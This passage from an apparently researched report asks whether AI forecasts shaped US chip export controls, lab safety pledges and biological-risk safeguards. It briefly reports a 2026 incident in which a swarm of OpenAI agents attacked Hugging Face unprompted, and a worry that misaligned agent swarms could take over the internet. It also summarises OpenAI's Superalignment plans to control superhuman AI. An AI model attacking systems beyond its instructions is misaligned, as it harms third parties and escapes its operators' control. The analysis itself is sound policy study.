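Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council and now heads national security policy at Anthropic, put less weight on the official reason. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he said language model development had been "a big focus" in 2022, but that the chips' potential use in weapons design was easiest for people to understand. He said the chips could help design weapons, but not on a scale that export controls would really affect. His interviewer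 guessed that perhaps 0.5% to 2% of the chips went to nuclear modelling and similar work.

Chhabra's point is plausible because a weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred chips may be able to smuggle them in, whereas Meta used 16,384 to train Llama 3.1. Controls on bulk sales are therefore better suited to slowing AI development than to stopping nuclear simulations. But the bureau argued for a broad rule on the grounds that China deliberately merges its civilian and military industries, so an exporter often can't tell where a chip will end up. The breadth of the controls is therefore consistent with either motive, slowing AI development or stopping nuclear simulations.

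Sullivan's own accounts vary. In mid-2025, he told The Cognitive Revolution in *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that the original impetus was simply that the United States should not supply a competitor with something it could use to gain a military advantage. He said language models then changed his team's thinking about what to restrict. In early 2026, he told The Wire China in *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* that even before ChatGPT his team "had conviction that AI was going to transform basically everything". Both accounts could be true, but the earlier one gives AI forecasts a smaller role in 2022.

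He was also unsure when powerful AI would arrive. He thought it was distinctly possible within a couple of years and that policy had to allow for it, but he did not think it was certain even by 2030. In 2016, Karnofsky had reasoned in much the same way about a 10% chance.

All three men were speaking after ChatGPT had made early belief in AI look wise, and Chhabra's employer campaigns for export controls. But part of Buchanan's story is easy to check, because he argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that the United States should worry less about data and more about computing power. The rule came out several weeks before ChatGPT, so the public excitement that followed can't have caused both the conviction and the controls. The claim that a forecast influenced the 2022 decision therefore passes Collier's hoop test.

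### The people behind the scenes

Muehlhauser, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker, cites the chip controls as arguably an example of concrete progress on worst-case AI risks. He credits most such progress to dozens of people who worked for years, largely out of public view, and says many of them had been influenced much earlier by writing on AI risk. He was arguing that public campaigns are only a small part of what is needed.

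The first half of his claim fits the careers of the people involved. Buchanan and Khan had both worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that opened in 2019 with funding from Open Philanthropy. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, also joined the Biden White House, then left in 2022 to run RAND. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that many of his colleagues had written about the theory behind the controls in 2019 and 2020. He recalled someone telling him in a meeting that he had worked out the theory, but government was about practice.

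CSET may therefore have contributed mainly through its staff, because some of its researchers had become officials who already knew the research. The other think tanks have weaker links to the 2022 rule. Matheny's move to RAND connects it to the people behind the controls but doesn't show that RAND research shaped the rule. Estevez told an audience at CNAS that before taking the job he had phoned Martijn Rasser, a CNAS director who had written that the bureau was the most important agency nobody had heard of. The call is evidence that Estevez was in contact with CNAS, but not that CNAS affected which chips the bureau restricted.

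The other half of Muehlhauser's claim, that writing on AI risk had influenced many of these people, has less support. Buchanan said he moved from cyber operations to AI because AI raised larger questions about intelligence and what technology could do. None of the three officials gave the danger of AI escaping human control as a reason for the 2022 rule. Sullivan took that danger seriously but found it "too imponderable" for now, and preferred to work on security, economic and social problems. The forecasts the three officials described were about how powerful AI would become and who would have it.

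Muehlhauser may know things about these people that they would not mention in an interview. But he worked for a funder that had backed some of them, so he has an incentive to think the network succeeded.

### Would rivalry with China have been enough?

The United States was restricting Chinese technology companies before any of this group took office. Sullivan credited the first Trump administration with pioneering the approach by keeping China from buying the Dutch company ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines. Chhabra thought the Chinese government had stopped trusting American suppliers after that administration's actions against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. The October 2022 rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations the bureau had listed between 2015 and 2021, including four it linked to supercomputers used for nuclear weapons work.

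GZERO Media's *The US, China, and chips* presents the controls as an expansion of the trade war that began in earnest under Trump. A law journal's account, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, describes them as part of a broad strategy for competing with China. Sullivan already believed when he took office in 2021 that China was determined to become the world's leading power. He would probably have approved some new technology controls even without hearing about scaling laws.

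Rivalry with China doesn't explain why the administration chose to restrict AI chips. If it had only wanted to hold China back, it could have kept to tariffs, added more military suppliers to its lists or restricted chipmaking equipment alone. According to CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023), officials had previously blocked a chip if its likely use was military or if selling it would cost the United States its advantage in a technology with military uses. The new rule restricted a whole class of commercial products by performance. A belief that compute decides who leads in AI helps explain that step, especially since, as Buchanan recalled, few people in government were then paying attention to AI.

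Other considerations made the controls less strict than the forecasters in the White House would have chosen on their own. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, from November 2025, Sullivan listed the risk of Chinese retaliation, the need for support from allies and American companies, and the wish to spare ordinary commercial trade. Buchanan had wanted a much more aggressive policy, including a near-total ban on selling chipmaking equipment to China. The administration chose to negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments instead, and China bought a great deal more equipment in the meantime.

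### Revision and reversal

The administration tightened the chip rules in October 2023, partly to close a loophole, according to Sullivan. One of the 2022 rule's tests was interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with others, and chipmakers had reduced that speed to keep selling powerful chips to China. Officials added a measure of performance density, which Buchanan wished they had used from the start. Closing this loophole did not require a new forecast, though Sullivan's remark that language models had changed his view of what to restrict may apply to the revision. He did not connect the remark to a particular rule.

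The AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 was much more forward-looking. Its 10²⁶ threshold applied to models larger than any that a developer had yet released. The Framework also sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy AI chips with few limits, China and other adversaries could not buy them, and most of the world faced caps. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, called the caps unprecedented.

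Two months later Buchanan told the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, that the administration had been "building a foundation" for something that would arrive after it left office. That is an explicit forecast, but he was describing AI policy as a whole, so it is weak evidence that forecasts shaped the caps.

In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew the Framework and announced a deal that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had to promote American technology as well as protect it. In The Ringer's *American Democracy As We Know It Might Not Survive This Technology* (2026), Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, described the administration's view as a Silicon Valley one, in which America gains when the world builds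 on its chips. That argument is more about markets than about what AI will be able to do.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to vetted Chinese customers (Kuo 2025, *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*). Sullivan told The Wire China that the Biden administration would not have allowed the sales, and that the United States was solving China's biggest problem in frontier AI by approving them. He thought Trump saw China mainly as a trading partner and wanted a deal. Sullivan is a political opponent of Trump, but the threat of Chinese restrictions on rare earths had given Trump a practical reason to compromise.

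Between 2022 and 2025 the evidence that more compute produces more capable AI became much stronger, yet the government loosened its controls. A forecast of powerful AI evidently did not settle the policy, because two administrations could agree on it and still disagree about whether selling chips strengthens China or keeps it dependent on American suppliers. CSIS described a version of this dispute in 2022, when critics predicted that the controls would give Chinese chip designers the customers they needed to catch up. Chhabra argues that China will build its own industry whatever the United States sells it, as it has in other sectors.

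The value of the controls should also depend on when transformative AI arrives, although Buchanan's case for them didn't rely on a date. Egan cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match an ability about 27 months later, if its algorithms were equally good. That delay could be decisive if transformative AI arrived during it. If such AI were 25 years away, the controls would probably be much less useful, because China would have time to build its own chip industry. Sullivan's interviewer on The Cognitive Revolution similarly expected the controls to work in the short term, but was much less sure about them if there was no AGI by 2030.

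### Grading the controls

No specific forecast of AI progress was a *stated basis* for the October 2022 rule. The bureau and Estevez defended it by citing existing military uses and surveillance, and Sullivan's speech predicted only that computing would be important. The scaling-laws research counts as *read*, based on Buchanan's testimony. The rule's performance limits are *built-in triggers* for a licence requirement, but they apply to chip performance rather than AI progress or risk.

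The forecast probably had *counterfactual influence* on the choice of AI chips as a target and on the decision to restrict them before ChatGPT's release. It probably had much less influence on whether the United States would tighten technology controls on China at all. Searching for citations can exaggerate a forecast's influence, but it can also miss it, as it would here if Chhabra is right that officials published the reason that was easiest to explain.

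The memos that Buchanan's group sent to Sullivan in 2021 and 2022 would be the best evidence. If the group argued from scaling laws, and Sullivan's replies show that this persuaded him to restrict chips he would otherwise have left alone, the exchange would be close to proof that forecasts shaped the controls. Records of the debate between the Commerce, Defense, State and Energy departments would show which argument persuaded the doubters. Drafts of the technical limits might also help, but the interconnect test alone would not, since supercomputers for weapons research and large AI training runs both depend on fast links between chips. A Pentagon proposal from before 2021 to restrict the same chips for nuclear security would be strong evidence against the influence of forecasts.

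## Which laboratory safety commitments rested on forecasts of superintelligence?

AI companies have often published a forecast and a promise together, unlike the officials who restricted chip exports in 2022, who left their forecasts about AI out of the rule. Outsiders can therefore compare what a company expected with what it did. Several of the companies' forecasts concern *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people.

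### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter for its work on AGI, which it defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

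OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain and gave no date, but it still tied its commitment to a forecast. It suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The clause is therefore close to a *built-in trigger*, though an unusual one, because it depends on a prediction instead of a measurement of compute or capability. OpenAI didn't specify who would estimate the chance of success or judge whether the rival was safety-conscious, and it planned to work out the details case by case.

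In January 2026 Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from building its own successors, a passage Lockwood quotes. Even if OpenAI had agreed with him, it would not have had to stop competing, because "may be" is weaker than the better-than-even chance the clause requires, and the clause applies only when the rival is ahead. OpenAI was aiming to build its own automated AI researcher by March 2028. Two companies could both expect AGI within two years, and neither would have to stop competing as long as each thought it would get there first.

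OpenAI nevertheless cited the clause in its strategy post *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tied its incentives to a good outcome. In April 2026 it published new guiding principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website that June with the clause intact, so it is unclear whether the promise holds. There is no public record of OpenAI helping a rival under the clause.

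### A fifth of OpenAI's compute

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023. According to its *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), superintelligence seemed far off but "could arrive this decade", and it might lead to human extinction. OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to solve the core technical problems of controlling such systems within four years, and dedicated 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, would lead the team.

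The team reasoned that existing alignment methods rely on people supervising AI systems, and that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It therefore planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use large amounts of compute to scale up that system's work. Other AI systems would help people evaluate its output. Researchers would also deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their tests detected the misalignment.

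OpenAI forecast only that superintelligence was possible within the decade. In a footnote, it said it was very uncertain how fast AI would progress and had focused on superintelligence rather than AGI to set a harder target. Karnofsky had argued similarly in 2016 that a 10% chance within 20 years was enough to act on. OpenAI gave the forecast as a reason for creating the team, and meeting the team's four-year goal would have produced a solution by mid-2027, before the decade ended.

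Leike called OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power the "largest investment in alignment ever made" (AIwire, 2023, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*). Ten months later, he and Sutskever left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it had never received anything close to 20%, and that company leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

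One source said nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. The table shows three interpretations the source considered possible, as percentages of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The exact split in the last row is an example.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
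| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

Under the largest reading, OpenAI promised four times as much compute as under the others. Under the last, it could have claimed to be on schedule when it disbanded the team. The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as that total grew, because the promise was for a fifth of what the company had in July 2023. If the total doubled every year, that amount would be 10% of it after one year and 2.5% after three.

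OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem and expected many teams to contribute, so it could in principle have kept its promise by giving the compute to other alignment researchers, and Kahn's sources described only the Superalignment team. But no evidence has emerged that the missing compute went to other alignment work, and Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

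Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI rehired Altman after its staff rebelled, but Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only person with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning, which would mean the firing didn't cause it. All the sources spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company.

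Leike and OpenAI's leaders may also have honestly disagreed about research. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. They didn't justify this by saying that superintelligence was further away. In October 2025 OpenAI's new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still thought it might be less than a decade away.

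### Anthropic's first safety policy

In March 2023 Anthropic predicted in its "Core Views" on AI safety that AI would have a very large impact, possibly within the coming decade. It gave this forecast as a reason to study safety urgently, and argued that much of the research required access to the most capable models.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy followed in September. It tied safeguards to capability thresholds, and the company promised to pause training if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The forecast helps explain why Anthropic wanted such a policy, but the rule does not depend on when a model reaches a threshold.

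Anthropic has kept some of these promises and revised others. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it reached the third, including the tests that would warn when a model was approaching the fourth. When it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level in May 2025, its policy contained general capability thresholds for the fourth level but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic said that the 2023 version was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It therefore followed the policy in force but did not keep its original promise.

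### Forecasts inside Google DeepMind

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published a paper on its approach to AGI safety. Its researchers considered it plausible that very powerful AI would arrive by 2030, and they cited this as a reason for choosing safety methods they could put into practice quickly if it did. But the paper is a research plan and contains few promises that an outsider could check.

According to Epoch AI (2026), DeepMind also commissioned the forecast *AI in 2030*. Epoch AI extended existing trends in compute, electricity and training data to the end of the decade and concluded that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined. It then projected how much AI might improve at software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction. The commission doesn't show what DeepMind did with the forecast.

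The evidence is somewhat better for another commission, a method called the Rosetta Stone. Developers test different models on different benchmarks, which makes the scores hard to compare. If researchers have run models A and B on one benchmark and models B and C on another, they can use model B's results to place all three models on one scale. With enough such links, they can follow progress over several years even though no single benchmark covers the whole period.

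Shah told Epoch AI that DeepMind used this approach to understand its internal models, which "supports a wide variety of decision-making". He gave no example of a decision that the approach had changed. He and his colleagues were also extending it to forecast dangerous capabilities. He found that work promising but wasn't yet sure whether DeepMind would use it. Epoch AI published his remark as a testimonial in a report that also asked for donations, so it had a reason to choose favourable comments.

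### From a withdrawn pledge to calls for slower progress

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause from version 3 of its policy. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A month earlier, Amodei had written that AI might be one to two years from building its own successors.

A forecast of short timelines can support making the pledge or withdrawing it, depending on what a company thinks its rivals will do. Short timelines can be a reason for caution, and on that ground alone Anthropic would have had more reason to keep the pledge in 2026 than it had to make it in 2023. But they also make pausing riskier, because a company that stops for three months while its rivals approach powerful AI may lose its chance to influence how they build it.

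In July 2026, employees of AI companies called for slower development in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Amodei linked to the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adopted its phrase and argued that companies must improve their models more slowly. The letter therefore counts as *cited*, but the link is only weak evidence that the letter changed his mind.

Amodei gave two reasons of his own. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build the next generation, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked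 computers, and he thought the damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers would have learned little from them about future dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is about how useful a delay would be, and he could have made it without a new forecast of when AI would become dangerous.

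Amodei told CBS News that exponential progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down", but he had expected rapid progress for years. His January forecast already gave a short timeline, yet he did not propose slowing down when Anthropic revised its policy in February. The new acceleration and the July incident explain the timing of his call better than the forecast does.

He proposed three steps:

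1. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could verify its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

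Anthropic committed itself only to the first. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Altman replied that OpenAI would also let in such evaluators. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported him saying that pacing the frontier had been "a primary topic" of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. If he is right, OpenAI was considering slower development before Amodei's essay came out, so the essay is less likely to have caused Altman's promise. Elon Musk, who also endorsed Amodei's call, expected research to continue at the same speed but thought companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

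### Evaluators, a delay and a 14-day wait

The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the access as already granted, but negotiations took another month. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

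On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings but could demand narrow redactions. METR could dispute these in public but could not reveal what Anthropic had removed.

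Other evaluators got less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needed the company's permission to publish. Experts told Reuters, in a report carried by CNA, that evaluators may not be independent if the companies choose them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi called the commitment excellent but thought it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", because protecting trade secrets made full access expensive and inconvenient.

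That criticism is fair if "employee-like" means the access of an engineer who works on the models. METR's access is closer to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Even so, Anthropic largely kept a specific promise with at least one evaluator within five weeks. OpenAI had not yet fulfilled its matching commitment in mid-October, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

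Anthropic announced further steps on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for laws on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, self-improvement and the pace of development, and presented the company's own actions as first steps towards them. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarised several of those actions:

- Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. It would wait longer if its safeguards weren't good enough by then.
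- It transferred dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than 100 others.
- It began requiring tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models.
- It would test a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it would not use the model for research aimed at making later models more capable.

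Anthropic said it had acted proactively and that no security incident had caused the training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

These changes are real but small compared with the forecasts that motivated them. Six weeks is about a ninth of one year, the shorter delay that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk, and it slows only one company. He wanted the law to require companies to wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using major new models to improve their successors, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that he might extend the 14 days over time.

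The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* pointed out that both Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing new models that autumn. The companies replied that they meant to moderate the pace of development, not to stop it. Amodei still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He didn't say what evidence would persuade him, and thezvi saw no explanation of how he would find out that he was wrong. Outsiders therefore have even less to check in this promise than in the pledge Anthropic withdrew in February.

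### Conviction or commercial advantage?

OpenAI ended its Superalignment announcement with a job advertisement, telling machine learning researchers that this was "your time to make the switch". The advertisement is weak evidence (a "straw in the wind", in Collier's terms) that the commitments served recruitment, because a company that sincerely expected superintelligence within the decade would also need to hire people to work on it.

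Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. Those companies then take more interest in the practice, which he calls a "race to the top". If he is right, a commitment can be sincere and also attract staff. thezvi worried that candidates might praise a practice just to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits.

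What a company gives up is better evidence of its commitment than what it announces. OpenAI got publicity for its compute promise on the first day, while the costs came later, in quarterly budgets that outsiders could not see. The team then did not get the promised compute. One would expect this if OpenAI had made the promise mainly to attract talent and attention, but also if its leaders had meant it and later disagreed about research or fallen out with Sutskever.

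Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. However, the company had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November, so it had new products to sell while it waited.

The delay also became public less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and its shares rose 5% that day. The timing is poor evidence of motive, because a newly listed company may want to look responsible but also has a strong reason to grow quickly. Before the listing, Anthropic had repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests.

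The forecasts probably changed what the companies worked on more than how much they gave up for safety. OpenAI already had an alignment team, and most of its members joined Superalignment. The company would hardly have reorganised them around controlling superintelligence within four years if it had seen no chance of superintelligence before 2060. But the forecast didn't ensure that they got their compute, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause despite Amodei's short timeline.

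### The same forecasts as a reason to build faster

The companies also used their expectations of powerful AI to justify building it. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have enough influence over AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy would be insufficient. It later wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. By this reasoning, a forecast of dangerous AI is a reason to train larger models sooner.

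Amodei acknowledges the conflict. He thinks other companies are more likely to copy Anthropic's safety practices if it is ahead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. thezvi thinks this is a poor bargain because he considers Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" and rivals copy its speed as well as its practices. They disagree mainly about whether having a careful company in the lead makes the outcome safer, and forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can't resolve that disagreement.

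In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the same day, it completed a corporate restructuring that made it easier to raise capital. Investors had an obvious reason to like the target, but OpenAI's 2023 safety plan had also depended on building an automated researcher to work on alignment. A system that can design and run alignment experiments can probably also design and run experiments that make models more capable. A year later, Amodei wanted to slow down this use of AI to improve AI.

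During Anthropic's 14-day wait, the company can use a new model for safety and security research once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. This separation may be hard to enforce because some techniques serve both purposes. In 2023 OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, among its alignment techniques, but it also helped make ChatGPT a useful product.

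## How did biological-uplift tests trigger laboratory safeguards?

Between May and August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added safeguards against biological misuse under company rules based on what a finished model can do. None had established that its model was dangerous enough to need the safeguards, and only Anthropic reported a controlled trial with human participants.

### From a threat model to a rule

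The process begins with a *threat model*, an account of who might cause harm and what help they would need. Anthropic worried mainly about people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to cause something as destructive as a pandemic. After consulting specialists at Deloitte, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and elsewhere, it concluded that an AI model would help these people most by advising them repeatedly over a long project. It was less concerned about a model giving them single facts that anyone can look up.

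Next, the company sets a capability threshold. Anthropic calls this one CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic scientific or technical education make, acquire or use such weapons. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said it measures this help against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. The fixed date matters because a company that compared each model only with the previous one might never see a significant increase.

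Companies can't test a model by letting amateurs try to build a biological weapon with it, so they use substitutes. The cheapest are sets of exam questions. Companies also give models long tasks to complete alone and ask specialists to probe them for dangerous advice (red-teaming). Low scores are reassuring because a model can't pass on knowledge it lacks. High scores are harder to interpret, since a model may do well on an exam and still be bad at guiding a beginner.

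An uplift trial tests more directly whether a model's coaching helps, by comparing plans written by people who use the model with plans written by people who have only a search engine. If the plans are equally good, the model hasn't helped, however expert its answers sound. Such trials are expensive and slow, and Anthropic relied mostly on tests that could show a model was safely below the threshold.

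Under Anthropic's policy, a model with an unclear test result needs the same stricter safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), as a model with a bad one.

### Testing Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had released its previous leading model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under its ordinary ASL-2 safeguards because it scored well below the threshold in tests. But the model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, which was one reason Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 early. Anthropic decided to use the new safeguards on its next leading model even if it had not determined that they were necessary, partly because it expected to need practice using them.

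That next model was Opus 4. In its uplift trial, described earlier, groups of 8 to 10 people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic hired the participants through two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. Participants could use any software but got no hints on how to use it. The uplift in the table is a group's average score divided by the control group's. Sonnet 4 is a smaller model that Anthropic released alongside Opus 4.

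| Tools available | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Basic internet resources only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Also Claude 3.7 Sonnet (earlier trial, updated marking) | not given | 1.53 |
| Also Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Also Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

In its threat analysis, Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic considered the result too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

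That caution was reasonable because the trial was so small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have given an uplift of 2.86, above the limit. In a group of ten, one person scoring 30 points lower would reduce the average by those three points.

The upper limit is harder to defend. Ho and Berg pointed out that five times the control group's 25% is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift in this trial was fourfold, so no model could have reached the level that Anthropic called a significant additional risk. Anthropic didn't disclose the maximum score, how it had derived the limits or what was in Deloitte's marking scheme. It may have withheld some of this to avoid helping an attacker, but Ho and Berg doubted that the range of possible scores was dangerous information.

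The other tests pointed in different directions:

- In two long virology tasks that the model completed alone, a score below 50% would rule out ASL-3 and one above 80% would count as evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and about 64%.
- Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the 27 that Anthropic had set as its threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had managed 18.
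- On a virology test with images, experts average 22.1%. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than that, so the test could no longer show which models were safely below the threshold.
- Deloitte's red-teamers thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

Anthropic did not use a formula to combine these results. Opus 4 exceeded the upper threshold on one virology task and fell far short on the knowledge questions. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Anthropic's method called for further evaluation of scores in that zone, but the company judged from all the evidence that ordinary safeguards were enough.

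Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company's modelling suggested someone might be able to use Opus 4 to synthesise "something like COVID" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He added that Anthropic was not claiming to know that the model was risky. The uplift trial supports this caveat more than the COVID example, because every participant's plan contained critical failures, including those written with Opus 4.

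### What the rule required

ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which covers how people use the model, and a security standard, which covers protecting its weights from theft. For deployment, Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers. These are additional language models that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for misuse afterwards, and Anthropic pays people who report reliable ways to defeat the safeguards. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions.

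The security measures include limits on how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, controls on the software that staff can run, and a requirement that two people authorise some actions. They are meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers. Perrigo reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by states.

The policy required safeguards that were robust against persistent attempts at misuse, but it didn't specify a failure rate. Anthropic said in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it could not base a risk estimate on solid real-world statistics, so it interpreted the rule as a duty to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that someone could read the rule more strictly, as covering unlikely paths too, but thought the benefit would not justify the burden.

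### How much did the trial change?

Opus 4 is the clearest documented case of a *built-in trigger*. Anthropic had a written policy, published the test results and activated the safeguards with the release. However, the trial probably had little *counterfactual influence* on whether Opus 4 got the safeguards, because Anthropic had already decided to protect its next leading model. If the uplift had been 1.6, the company would probably still have launched Opus 4 under ASL-3 and considered removing the safeguards later.

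There is a stronger case that the earlier tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had influence. Anthropic started preparing partly because of those tests and partly because of a forecast that models would keep improving. Without the forecast, Anthropic would have had no reason to act, since the model was well below the threshold.

The 2025 tests did affect which safeguards Sonnet 4 received. Anthropic could have applied ASL-3 to both new models or decided by model size, but it used the tests to justify ordinary safeguards for Sonnet 4, the smaller model. The evidence for that choice is weaker because the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change its conclusion.

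A company that judges its own tests has a reason to find its model safe. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year, and Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic didn't want the safeguards to affect customers. Choosing ASL-3 went against that short-term interest, which makes the decision more credible, though it also brought Anthropic publicity as a careful company.

### OpenAI and Google act without a trial

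In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs on a user's behalf. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rated the system "High" for biological and chemical risk. A model meets the threshold for that rating if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

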